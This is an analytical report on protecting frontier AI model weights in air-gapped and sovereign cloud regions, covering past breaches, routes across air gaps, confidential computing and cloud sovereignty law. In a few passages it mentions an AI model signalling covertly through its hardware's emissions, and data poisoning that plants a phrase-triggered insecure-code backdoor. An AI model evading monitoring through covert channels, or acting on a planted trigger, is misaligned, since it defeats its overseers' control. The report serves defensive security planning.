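A checksum can confirm that a file didn't change in transit, but not that it was safe before it was sent. If someone tampered with the fix before the build system finished with it, harmful code could pass all of these checks and cross the gap.

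Information sometimes has to leave the classified region too. If new storage software crashes there, the engineers who know it best are probably outside and cannot log in. They need information about the fault, and the most helpful may be a copy of the machine's memory, which could contain the region's secrets or a model's weights. The region needs either people who can repair the software without outside help or a very careful way of removing secrets from the reports it releases.

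### What the two clouds still share

The main thing classified regions share with the provider's ordinary cloud is source code. Microsoft wrote that it was working toward "commercial parity" for its government clouds, which means running the same services, probably with many of the same flaws. AWS lists its isolated partitions in the same public software development kit as its commercial regions, so customers can use the same tools with both. Most customers would see this overlap as a benefit, but it also lets an attacker study a service at leisure in the commercial cloud before looking for a way to reach the classified one.

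The build systems that turn this code into finished programs are probably shared too, at least for the core services. Writing and building everything twice would be expensive, and the providers describe their classified clouds as versions of their commercial ones.

Classified regions also share hardware designs with the ordinary cloud. Google relies on outside manufacturers for the racks it delivers, and AWS offers the same Amazon and Nvidia chip families to classified and commercial customers. Operators of a classified region can inspect deliveries and control who touches them, but they can't easily avoid a fault in a chip's design.

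A region with separate staff still depends on the provider's executives, who decide how much to spend on security and which products come first. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It also cited a separate break-in, disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers working for a state reached Microsoft's source code and internal systems. Stolen code could help such hackers find flaws in every cloud that uses it, including those they cannot yet reach.

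### The key that opened government mail

The inquiry's main subject was an attack in May and June 2023 by the group Storm-0558, which investigators link to China. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. A cloud's identity system uses such keys to sign tokens, which other services check to identify a user. With the key, the group could forge tokens and impersonate almost anyone.

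The attackers read mail at 22 organizations and in more than 500 individual accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key, combined with a flaw in Microsoft's software, could open essentially any account in Exchange Online, the company's cloud email service.

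That flaw was a failure to keep two identity systems separate. Microsoft has one for consumers and another for organizations, and the stolen key belonged to the consumer system. In 2018 the company began publishing the keys for both in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with either. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the developers of the mail system started using this shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that their software library would check whether a key was for consumers or organizations. As a result, the mail system accepted consumer keys for government and business accounts.

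Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft's leading theory is that operational mistakes let the key leave the isolated network where the company signs tokens, and that the attackers then used an engineer's account to find it on the ordinary corporate network. Microsoft first said the key had left in a crash report that staff moved out for debugging. It later said it had found no such report containing the key, though its rules at the time would have allowed the move. It has since banned moving crash reports out this way.

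The theory may be wrong, but it is worrying for anyone who plans to isolate a model. Under this theory, staff carried the secret out of the isolated network themselves during routine maintenance, and scanning tools missed it.

The State Department had bought a version of Microsoft's service meant for government agencies, but the attackers got in anyway. They could not have reached an air-gapped region the same way, because they used their forged passes over the internet and had no connection to a Top Secret mail server. Even if that server had contained the same flaw and wrongly trusted the same key, they would first have needed a way to connect to it.

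Microsoft had not noticed the attack. State Department staff caught it using an alert they had built from a log that Microsoft then sold only as part of a premium service. The operators of a classified region with poor logs could be just as slow to detect a stolen key, and there would be fewer outsiders to alert them.

### The flaw that reached every customer

The second failure was a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organizations, that led to no known theft. In July 2025 a security researcher found that a pass from a test account could work in other organizations' accounts. Microsoft's own services used these passes to act for users, and an old part of the system failed to check which organization a pass came from. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's write-up, explains that an attacker could have posed as the top administrator of almost any customer in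 the world.

From there the attacker could have created users, changed permissions and taken over mail, files and machines in Microsoft's cloud. The victim's logs would have recorded most changes, but not reads of the user directory. Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days of the first report and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates its severity 10, the maximum.

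The researcher thought the attack probably could not reach Microsoft's separate national clouds from the public cloud, because they sign access tokens with their own keys. The researcher also thought it would likely have worked between customers inside the same national cloud, but did not test either guess because they had no account in a national cloud.

If both guesses are right, separate keys would have kept outsiders away without removing the flaw. That is a large benefit, but in a classified region used by many contractors, a flaw of this kind could still let a spy at one company into another's systems. A frontier developer would be safer in a region it did not share, or at least in one where access to its weights required an additional key that the identity system could not issue.

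In the two cases, separation worked fairly well against outsiders. The cases are weaker evidence about how it would work against a state that can place someone inside, since neither attack began from the inside.

### What the government checks before approving a region

Under ICD 503, the provider documents its system and safeguards, testers examine them, and a senior official authorizes the system if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. AWS says Diode has an approved security plan and passed an assessment by a joint test team. The team used *SP 800-53*, NIST's catalog of security measures, which AWS also cites for its Top Secret cloud.

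The Defense Department's cloud security guide defines Impact Level 6, and DISA grants approval at that level. The approval is called provisional because it covers only the provider's part of the system, so customers still need approval for what they build in the region. It also applies only to named services, so a new service does not become available for Secret work just because it runs in an approved building.

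Google's approved services include servers with AI chips, tools for running models and versions of Gemini, which shows that the government is willing to use AI in an isolated cloud. A developer can't tell from the approval whether the same cloud could protect a training run from a determined state, because the rules exist to protect the government's information rather than a company's weights.

### Where the rules miss AI training

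The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis of *SP 800-53* and several other widely used standards found that much of their content still applies to frontier training, but that they lack specific protection for some of the most valuable things in an AI data center. One is the checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that engineers save so that they can resume after a failure. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, though an operator may think of it as a backup.

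The standards also reflect an older view of where threats appear, putting much of the inspection at the edge of a network, where data enters and leaves. But within a training cluster, most traffic moves between chips, over fast links that often have no place to install an inspection tool. FAI therefore wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as highly privileged, with strict limits on who can read or change it.

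Another gap is in the small controllers built into servers, which help staff manage thousands of machines by letting them restart a machine or replace its firmware, the basic software that starts before anything else. An intruder who takes over the network that manages these controllers could spread through the whole cluster, perhaps at a level that ordinary security software doesn't inspect. FAI recommends isolating that network and vetting firmware suppliers, though AI companies have few suppliers to choose from and therefore little power to make demands.

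Classified facilities already do better on one of FAI's points, the radio and other signals that equipment gives off. Rules for classified sites are more likely to cover these signals than ordinary data center standards, which rarely do.

NIST is addressing the same problem in its draft *SP 800-239*, which covers both training and inference. It released the draft in the summer of 2026 and accepted public comments until September 25. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* lists threats that a conventional review could easily overlook, such as faulty hardware that silently produces wrong numbers, and attackers who might intercept traffic between data centers when training is spread across several of them. The draft recommends confidential computing, close monitoring of the gateways through which people use a model, and human approval for critical steps such as deploying a model.

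NIST's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project. The rules for classified regions are strongest on buildings and staff, so a developer could combine them with NIST's advice on computing to cover most of what it needs to secure. It would still have to write the rules for model checkpoints and chip-to-chip traffic largely by itself, and persuade an authorizing official to accept them.

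## What attackers can still reach in an isolated region

Isolating a region stops intruders from logging in over the internet, but the region still has to take in software, equipment and data, and its machines emit faint signals. A determined state could use any of these to break in or get data out, and a bribed or careless employee would make that easier.

### The routes that remain

A tampered software update is the most direct route, because the region's own staff install it. The attacker's code then runs inside the region with the same permissions the genuine update would have had. Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting the damage with weight enclaves, which are isolated sections of the network for systems allowed to access the model weights. Only software that staff had tested and digitally signed could run in an enclave, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. The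 AI chips would also check the signatures. But a signature can't show that a program is safe, so this defense depends on the testers detecting any tampering.

USB drives and other removable media can carry malware in and stolen files out. If staff move the same drive back and forth, the attacker can also send new instructions. The security company ESET (2021) advises operators to remove or disable USB ports where possible, clean every drive before anyone plugs it in, stop computers from running programs stored on drives, and regularly inspect the isolated machines. A transfer system such as AWS's Diode replaces the drives, but someone still has to decide which files are safe to send.

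Chips and firmware are harder to inspect, and someone who alters them gains control beneath the operating system. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies an AI chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. They want buyers to vet suppliers, examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and use chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. They also want buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code. Confirming that a security feature works doesn't rule out a hidden circuit. A US government program of trusted chip factories might help with some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

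Equipment also leaks information through radio waves and changes in its power use. Researchers regularly demonstrate new ways to exploit this. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) describes how a team at Shandong University made a computer's video cable transmit data to a nearby receiver at up to 8.1 megabits per second, much faster than earlier methods. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026), published in October, describes a technique that leaks data through a computer's USB power controls. Both techniques work only if the attacker already has malicious software on the machine.

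Even at TrojPix's top speed, leaking a terabyte would take more than 11 days, and a frontier model takes up several terabytes. An encryption key of a few hundred bits would leak almost instantly. Leaking signals are therefore probably a greater danger to keys and research notes than to model weights. They are also probably a greater danger to staff workstations than to servers, which rarely have a screen attached.

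The main defense is shielding. Thiergart and colleagues propose shielding the rooms, filtering the power supply and banning wireless devices. Systems that handle protected weights would also sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The draft leaves open whether the racks need that much shielding. It also raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could communicate secretly by varying its hardware's emissions. Nobody would then need to plant malicious software, because the model would already be running on the machine.

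Training data may be the hardest route to close. A frontier model learns from vast amounts of text, code and images, most of it from outside the developer. An attacker who plants examples in that material, a technique known as data poisoning, can influence the model without reaching the region. For instance, the model might learn to write insecure code only after a particular phrase appears in its input. The attack can succeed even if no data leaves the region.

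Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening cleared it. People would review the flagged files, or at least a sample of them. The developer would also record which version of the screening software checked each file, so that it could recheck files when detection improved. But they concede that today's best defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that a solution needs research breakthroughs. Better buildings and stricter staff rules would not make these defenses sufficient.

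### The record of attacks on isolated networks

The most famous attack on an isolated network is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Investigators think it arrived on a USB drive, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel. The attackers wanted to break machines more than to steal files, and Thiergart fears the same kind of sabotage if two countries are racing to automate AI research.

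In December 2021 ESET published a survey of every known set of tools built to cross an air gap. It covered 17, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. All 17 were spying tools that attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET linked all of them to the kind of skilled, persistent hacking group that usually works for a state. Most let the attacker work entirely remotely, but a few apparently needed a collaborator on site. About half could only send information out, so attackers could not send the tools new commands once they were inside.

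ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using leaked signals to cross an air gap, so it urges operators to deal with USB drives before more exotic methods. That is sensible for an existing office, but shielding is harder to postpone when planning a new data center because much of it has to go in the walls.

Two cases reported since then involve a group known as GoldenJackal. ESET found the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019, and again in July 2021. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a national government organization in an EU country with a different toolset. Both toolsets used USB drives to reach air-gapped machines. ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years. ESET could not establish how the group first got into either organization, or which country it worked for.

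*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign discovered in December 2025 in which a North Korean group used removable media to pass commands and information between air-gapped systems. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that infected drives reached Japan's army during earthquake relief in March 2024. Soldiers connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The army's rules required staff to scan drives on receipt and during use, but nobody noticed the infection until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer.

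The Japanese case shows why the public record is incomplete. Security companies learn about new malicious software largely from reports their products send back, and machines on an isolated network don't send any. According to SecurityWeek, one tool in ESET's survey dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. ESET knows of three others only from Vault 7, a leak of documents from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and has never found a working copy of any of them. A capable state could well have other tools that nobody has leaked or detected.

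The Russian news report *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети* (Antipov, 2026), which draws on the security company Sygnia, describes an even longer delay, in which Chinese hackers spent ten years inside an isolated network before anyone noticed. However, "isolated" is a looser term than "air-gapped", and the case may be better evidence of poor monitoring than of attackers crossing a true air gap.

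Failed attempts to cross an air gap are also missing from the record, so developers can't use the known cases to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. USB drives may be overrepresented in these cases, because investigators can find a malicious file on a drive far more easily than a change to a chip. Attacks through hardware could therefore be more common than they appear.

The known victims also differ from an AI developer. Their attackers mostly wanted documents, which fit easily on one small drive, and used Windows tools that would not run on the Linux servers used for most AI training. This makes today's tools somewhat less worrying, but a state that badly wanted a frontier model could build new ones.

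Separation seems to have limited the damage in at least one recent case. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information. A person familiar with the incident told them that the breach involved no classified information.

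### Patching when AI finds the flaws

Old flaws are still dangerous behind an air gap. More than three-quarters of the tools in ESET's survey took advantage of how Windows handled certain files on USB drives. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws involving one of these file types over a decade, but those patches protect an isolated computer only after someone carries them in and installs them.

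Software companies are issuing far more patches because AI makes flaws quick and cheap to find. Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026 by the middle of the month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). An isolated region would not need every patch, but its staff would have to work out which ones applied, bring them across the gap, and test them.

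Publishing a patch can also help attackers. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to study patches and identify the flaws being fixed. Systems that have not installed the patch are then easier to attack, and an isolated region will usually be among the last to install it. The delay is less dangerous in an isolated region than on the open internet, because the attacker still needs a way to reach the flaw.

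Rushing out fixes can also cause outages. In the same month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several other organizations. Microsoft traced its own partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them.

The outage most relevant to isolated regions occurred on November 17 and disrupted NSANet, the internal network that US National Security Agency (NSA) employees use for classified communications (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the network worked only intermittently and that the agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters so that tens of thousands of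 people would not log in at once. One person told Matishak that the network had been unstable for weeks.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on patching. He told Fox News that after an October warning about PHP, a language that runs many websites, some patched systems did "not come back up" as expected. *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported a possible link to a series of software upgrades. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important capabilities were still working. Clayton's explanation is plausible, though the agency has not confirmed it. If he is right, the operators of a classified network faced the same pressure to patch quickly as everyone else, and patching disrupted the network.

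A bad patch would probably be harder to repair in an isolated region than in an ordinary cloud, because most of the people who wrote the software would have no access to the region. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, said in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that everything else depends on. In a training cluster, a failed patch could also leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

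For most flaws, an isolated region can reasonably test a patch on a separate copy of its systems before installing it. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, or about 1.4 percent. That figure leaves out flaws that states exploit in secret, so operators should not rely on it alone. They have good reason to patch the systems that read drives, receive files and check identities much sooner, because an attacker's file is likely to reach those first.

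Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks it will help defenders more. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting flaws. If Cappos is right, systems will be exposed for longer to flaws that attackers already know about, which strengthens the case for keeping the most valuable systems off the internet.

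### Whether the chips can protect the weights themselves

Since some attacks will get past the air gap, developers also want the weights to stay secret on a computer that an intruder controls. Confidential computing aims to do this with three protections. Memory isolation stops the rest of the computer from reading the memory an AI chip is using. Attestation lets the owner of the weights check the chip and its software before releasing the key that decrypts them. Encrypted links protect data as it moves between chips, which matters in training because the chips constantly exchange partial results.

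Confidential computing began with ordinary processors. Nvidia brought it to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. In an isolated region, it would partly protect the model weights if a bad update or an infected drive compromised the server around the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues find that Blackwell still does not meet SL5 requirements. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, which is often made by Intel or AMD. They want the AI chip to control these functions itself, so that a break in the processor would not expose the weights. They also object that chipmakers' promises about such products exclude physical attacks. Weights have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so the draft calls for tamper protection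 around the chip's cores and memory, which might erase secrets if someone interferes with it.

Current AI chips generally have a subtler gap. An intruder who controls the server may be unable to run their own program on the chip, but could perhaps run approved operations in an unplanned order that reveals the weights. The chip could accept only approved sequences, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, developers could combine small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data. This doesn't need the chipmaker's help but makes the software harder to write. The draft leaves open whether either approach would work for training, and whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

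Connecting many chips securely is also difficult. In August 2025, Nvidia's release notes listed only single-chip confidential modes for Blackwell (Nvidia, 2025). They also listed a protected mode for eight Hopper chips together, but the links between Hopper chips were unencrypted, according to gentic news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*. The same article cites a user's report that Blackwell's confidential mode turns off a feature for sending data to several chips at once, and that this cut one large model's performance by 61 percent.

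Nvidia, by contrast, says its chips can run models in confidential mode at up to 98 percent of normal speed. Both figures could be right, since Nvidia gives a best case and the user reported a problem with one model spread over several chips. Neither figure covers training, which relies heavily on communication between chips. The slowdown in training could therefore be closer to the user's figure, but one bug report is weak evidence for planning a data center.

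Physical attacks have become a more practical worry since autumn 2025, when academic teams published three of them, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, against the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors. The teams attached equipment costing between about $50 and $1,000 to a server's memory. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips too. A model's owner might then release the model's key to a machine with no protection.

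Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of these products. All three require someone to handle the server. In a rented commercial data center, a state might need only one technician with a few minutes alone at the right rack, but the guards, locked doors and two-person rules of a classified site make that access much harder to get. This is a good reason to treat the chips as one layer of security among several, as the SL5 Task Force does.

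Better chips would also leave some routes into the region open. Attestation confirms that a chip is running approved software, but that software may contain a flaw or a backdoor. Running a model in protected memory doesn't undo the effects of poisoned training data. And an air gap makes attestation harder, because an owner outside the region can't check the chips directly. The service that checks them and releases the keys has to run inside the region, where it becomes another target.

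In 2025 Google began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which uses the confidential computing features of Intel processors and Nvidia chips to protect the model outside Google's own buildings. The customer wants to keep its questions private, and Google needs some assurance that the customer's staff, who may run the machines, can't copy the weights. But a customer with the servers on its own premises has the physical access that the 2025 attacks required, so Google has to trust the customer as well as the chips. A developer might accept that risk for a model it has already released but not for one it is still training.

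## Whether a sovereign region is independent of the company that owns it

Customers of a sovereign region have to trust the provider and any government that can give the provider orders, whereas Google has to trust the customer when it installs its air-gapped cloud on the customer's premises. A foreign government could demand the customers' data. The provider, or its government, could cut the region off. Or the region's software could slowly deteriorate because nobody there can maintain it without the people who wrote it. A region may be well protected against one of these risks but not another, so a customer has to check each separately.

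Providers and critics also disagree about what sovereignty means. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored presentation, Mustafa Isik, AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, divides it into data sovereignty and operational sovereignty. The first concerns where data sits and who can access it, and the second concerns whether the cloud can keep working through a disruption. Neither definition mentions ownership, and Szczepanski (2026), in *AWS*, describes the company's approach as sovereignty by control instead. heise online's commentary *The sovereign cloud that isn't* argues that sovereignty depends on who can decide what happens to the data in a dispute. Ownership matters a great deal under that definition, because an owner can replace the managers and stop funding the service.

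### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon owns its European region through a group of German companies. The parent, AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, has three subsidiaries: one employs the staff, one owns and operates the infrastructure, and one holds the region's certificates. According to AWS, customers in the EU sign their contracts with another Amazon company, in Luxembourg.

The parent has two managing directors, both EU citizens living in the EU. Stéphane Israël runs operations. Stefan Hoechbauer oversees governance and compliance, and also leads AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. Both must act in the interests of the German company. AWS describes the region's advisory board as independent, although three of its five members work for Amazon.

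The technical separation goes further, since the region is its own partition, called aws-eusc, and customers with an ordinary AWS account have to open a new one to use it. The region has its own identity and billing systems, its own security operations center, and its own domain name servers, which use only European domain endings. It also has its own root certificate authority, so it doesn't have to rely on one outside the EU.

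The staff who run the region must live in the EU, and AWS is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) prefers a nationality rule, according to the heise online commentary. An American engineer who lives in Berlin would satisfy a residence rule but would still have to obey many American laws.

Most of the software comes from AWS's ordinary cloud. Becker (2026), in *AWS*, describes a gateway through which source code and updates enter the region after checks, and a small amount of approved routine information leaves. AWS says that customers' content never leaves the EU this way. European staff can use a copy of the source code, but only in emergencies. The region normally stays connected to AWS's private global network, which AWS says improves performance and reliability.

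### What outsiders have confirmed

In 2026, AWS announced that independent auditors had examined 69 of the region's services. They produced two main reports, a SOC 2 report, which is the format American accountants use for security controls, and a report based on C5, the BSI's catalog of cloud security requirements. The SOC 2 auditors confirmed that AWS had designed and put in place controls covering the European company structure, EU-resident staff, data storage in the EU and separation from other AWS regions.

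Both were Type 1 reports, which cover a single point in time. heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* noted that the harder Type 2 audits, which check whether controls work over a longer period, were still to come. AWS says it also wrote the sovereignty criteria in the SOC 2 report, drawing on European regulations and customer feedback. The auditors could therefore confirm that AWS was meeting its own criteria, but not that those criteria were sufficient.

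Customers have confirmed some narrower points. The field report *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, by cloudonaut, found that software tools have to send requests to different addresses than they use for the ordinary cloud. The consultancy Nordcloud, in *What we learned from piloting AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, expected the separate identity system to limit the damage from outages like those in Northern Virginia. It also found that the region had only two availability zones, or independent groups of data centers, while many companies require three for their most critical systems. Mogull, whose analysis drew on a colleague's tests on launch day, found that the standard tool for managing logins across many accounts was missing. These tests support AWS's claim that the region has a separate control plane, but they can't reveal a dependence that is hidden from customers.

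The most important claim is that the region could run indefinitely if someone cut it off. At the launch, BSI president Claudia Plattner said of operation without any links to the United States, "We have to test this now", according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. The BSI contributed to the region's design, so it is not completely impartial, but it does not sell a cloud of its own.

AWS scheduled a public test for October 24, 2026. Becker reported that for several hours AWS would disconnect the region from the company's private global network and close the gateway for code and updates. Traffic would travel over the region's own internet connections, which it buys from European providers. AWS staff living in the EU would run the test using only the region's own hardware and software. The test could well expose a hidden dependence on Amazon's network, but AWS set the conditions, and a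 few hours is too short for missing updates to cause trouble.

### European operators of American software

Amazon, Microsoft and Google use the word "sovereign" to mean very different things, according to Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026). Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud runs in the company's ordinary European data centers. Employees in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere, and customers can keep their encryption keys on hardware outside Microsoft's control. The parent company still keeps more control than it does under Amazon's arrangement, because the customer is using Microsoft's ordinary cloud.

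Microsoft also sells software that customers run on their own premises. On October 20, 2026, it expanded its sovereign offerings, with features including disconnected operation and AI that runs locally, according to Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026). The article warns that a customer can control operations without being independent of the supplier. For example, a ministry's own staff could run every machine and still need Microsoft to fix the software.

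Some European companies run American cloud software themselves. The French companies Capgemini and Orange own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud and office software to French public bodies and operators of critical services. The German software company SAP owns Delos, which does the same for Germany's public sector. The French defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology in French data centers. S3NS quarantines and examines Google's updates before installing them. In each case, the American company supplies the software but has no routine access to customers' data.

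Customers can operate an air-gapped Google installation themselves. BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, agreed in 2025 to install two in its own data centers. Because the product never needs a connection to Google, BWI would not have to reroute anything if relations with the United States broke down.

| Arrangement | Owner of the operator | Holder of the keys | Writer of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
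| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | AWS's European key service; customers can manage keys that AWS says it cannot access | Amazon |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft, or the customer on outside hardware | Microsoft |
| Bleu | Capgemini and Orange | Bleu or the customer | Microsoft |
| Delos | SAP | Delos or the customer | Microsoft |
| S3NS | Thales | S3NS or the customer | Google |
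| Google air-gapped at BWI | The German government | The customer | Google |

Europeans have taken over ownership and keys in several of these arrangements, but American companies write the code in all of them. Japan may end up in a similar position. *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Oracle, an American company, was the front-runner to build an air-gapped cloud for the Japanese government, which had not yet decided.

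### When an American order reaches data in Europe

The legal dispute centers on the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not apply there. The act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

Even under the act, American investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of European files, and a judge must find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The court must have jurisdiction over the company, and the company must control the data. American courts often decide whether a parent company controls a subsidiary's documents by asking whether it has the legal right or practical ability to get them.

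It is usually easy to decide whether a parent company controls an ordinary subsidiary's records when the parent's staff can open them. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is a harder case. Amazon could argue that its American staff can't access the data, and that the German managing directors would break European law by sending it. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, does restrict transfers made only because a foreign court ordered them. But an American judge might still find that Amazon has control, because the shareholders of a German GmbH can generally give its directors binding instructions, although the directors don't have to follow unlawful ones.

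European ownership reduces a provider's exposure to the act but doesn't eliminate it. AWS points out that the act applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, whatever its nationality, and Capgemini, Orange, SAP and Thales all do business there. An American court would still have to find that the company before it controlled the data, which would be hard to show for Microsoft if it really has no access to Bleu's systems.

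In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not, but added that it had never happened and that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded. His is the best-known answer on this subject, and any lawyer for an American provider would probably have had to say much the same.

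AWS makes a similar defense. It says it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. It also says it can comply only with demands it is technically able to meet, and that the CLOUD Act recognizes a provider's right to challenge an order that conflicts with another country's law. But the act's special procedure for such challenges covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. The EU had not concluded one by 2025. A provider can still raise the conflict under older legal principles, but the judge may order disclosure anyway.

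The technical defense is stronger, but it depends on Amazon's software staying as it is. In 2016 an American magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew before the courts settled whether such orders are lawful. A government that could require Amazon to change its European software might be able to remove the protection. The change would have to pass through the update gateway, where European staff might notice it.

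Customer-held keys protect stored files well, because the provider can hand over only encrypted data. They protect data less while a program is using it. Confidential computing narrows this gap, but only for customers who trust the chipmakers, and the large chipmakers are American too.

Mogull considers the AWS region safe for Europeans worried about American interference, because of its legal structure and technical controls. But analysts at theCUBE Research graded 40 offerings from seven large cloud companies and found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act, according to Anthony (2026) in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*. Airbus decided to move 70 critical applications from AWS to the French provider Scaleway to keep sensitive data away from American law that applies abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*.

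### How France and the EU grade independence

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, addresses the question with a pass-or-fail qualification called SecNumCloud. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24 percent of the provider, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent. Suppliers from outside the EU must have no technical means of accessing customers' data, and the provider must be able to operate the service on its own.

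SecNumCloud's ownership rules exclude the AWS European Sovereign Cloud because Amazon owns it, no matter how well AWS separates the machines. The rules do allow a European company to run American software. S3NS, which runs Google's software, obtained the qualification in December 2025, and Bleu, which runs Microsoft's, set out to obtain it too. The qualification is therefore good evidence that a provider can resist a foreign demand for data, but much weaker evidence that it could keep the software secure for ten years if Google or Microsoft stopped helping.

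The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 for the Commission's own purchases, uses grades instead. Buyers rate a service in eight areas, including ownership, law, operations, supply chain and technology, on a scale of five levels:

- Level 0: no sovereignty.
- Level 1: EU law formally applies, but non-EU companies control the service.
- Level 2: EU law applies and courts can enforce it, but important foreign dependencies remain.
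- Level 3: European organizations have real influence, and foreign control is marginal.
- Level 4: Europeans have complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

A buyer can set a minimum level in each area, reject any bid that falls short, and compare the rest by a weighted score, in which supply chain counts for 20 percent and legal matters for 10 percent. This method shows differences that SecNumCloud misses. The AWS region would probably do well on data location and poorly on supply chain, while Bleu would do better on ownership but have similar trouble with technology. The total score is less useful because a high mark for security can offset a low mark for ownership, so a customer with one overriding concern should look at the relevant area rather than the total.

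On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four tiers of sovereignty for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) concludes that the CLOUD Act would prevent any American provider from legally meeting the standards. The proposal may change before it becomes law, and providers have an interest in changing such rules. The Bundestag's lobby register, in *Europäisches Zertifizierungsschema für die Cybersicherheit von Cloud-Diensten (EUCS)* (2026), lists AWS as lobbying to remove sovereignty requirements from a separate European certification scheme.

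### Running alone for a week and for ten years

Europeans worry about being cut off partly because of recent events. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone followed a year later.

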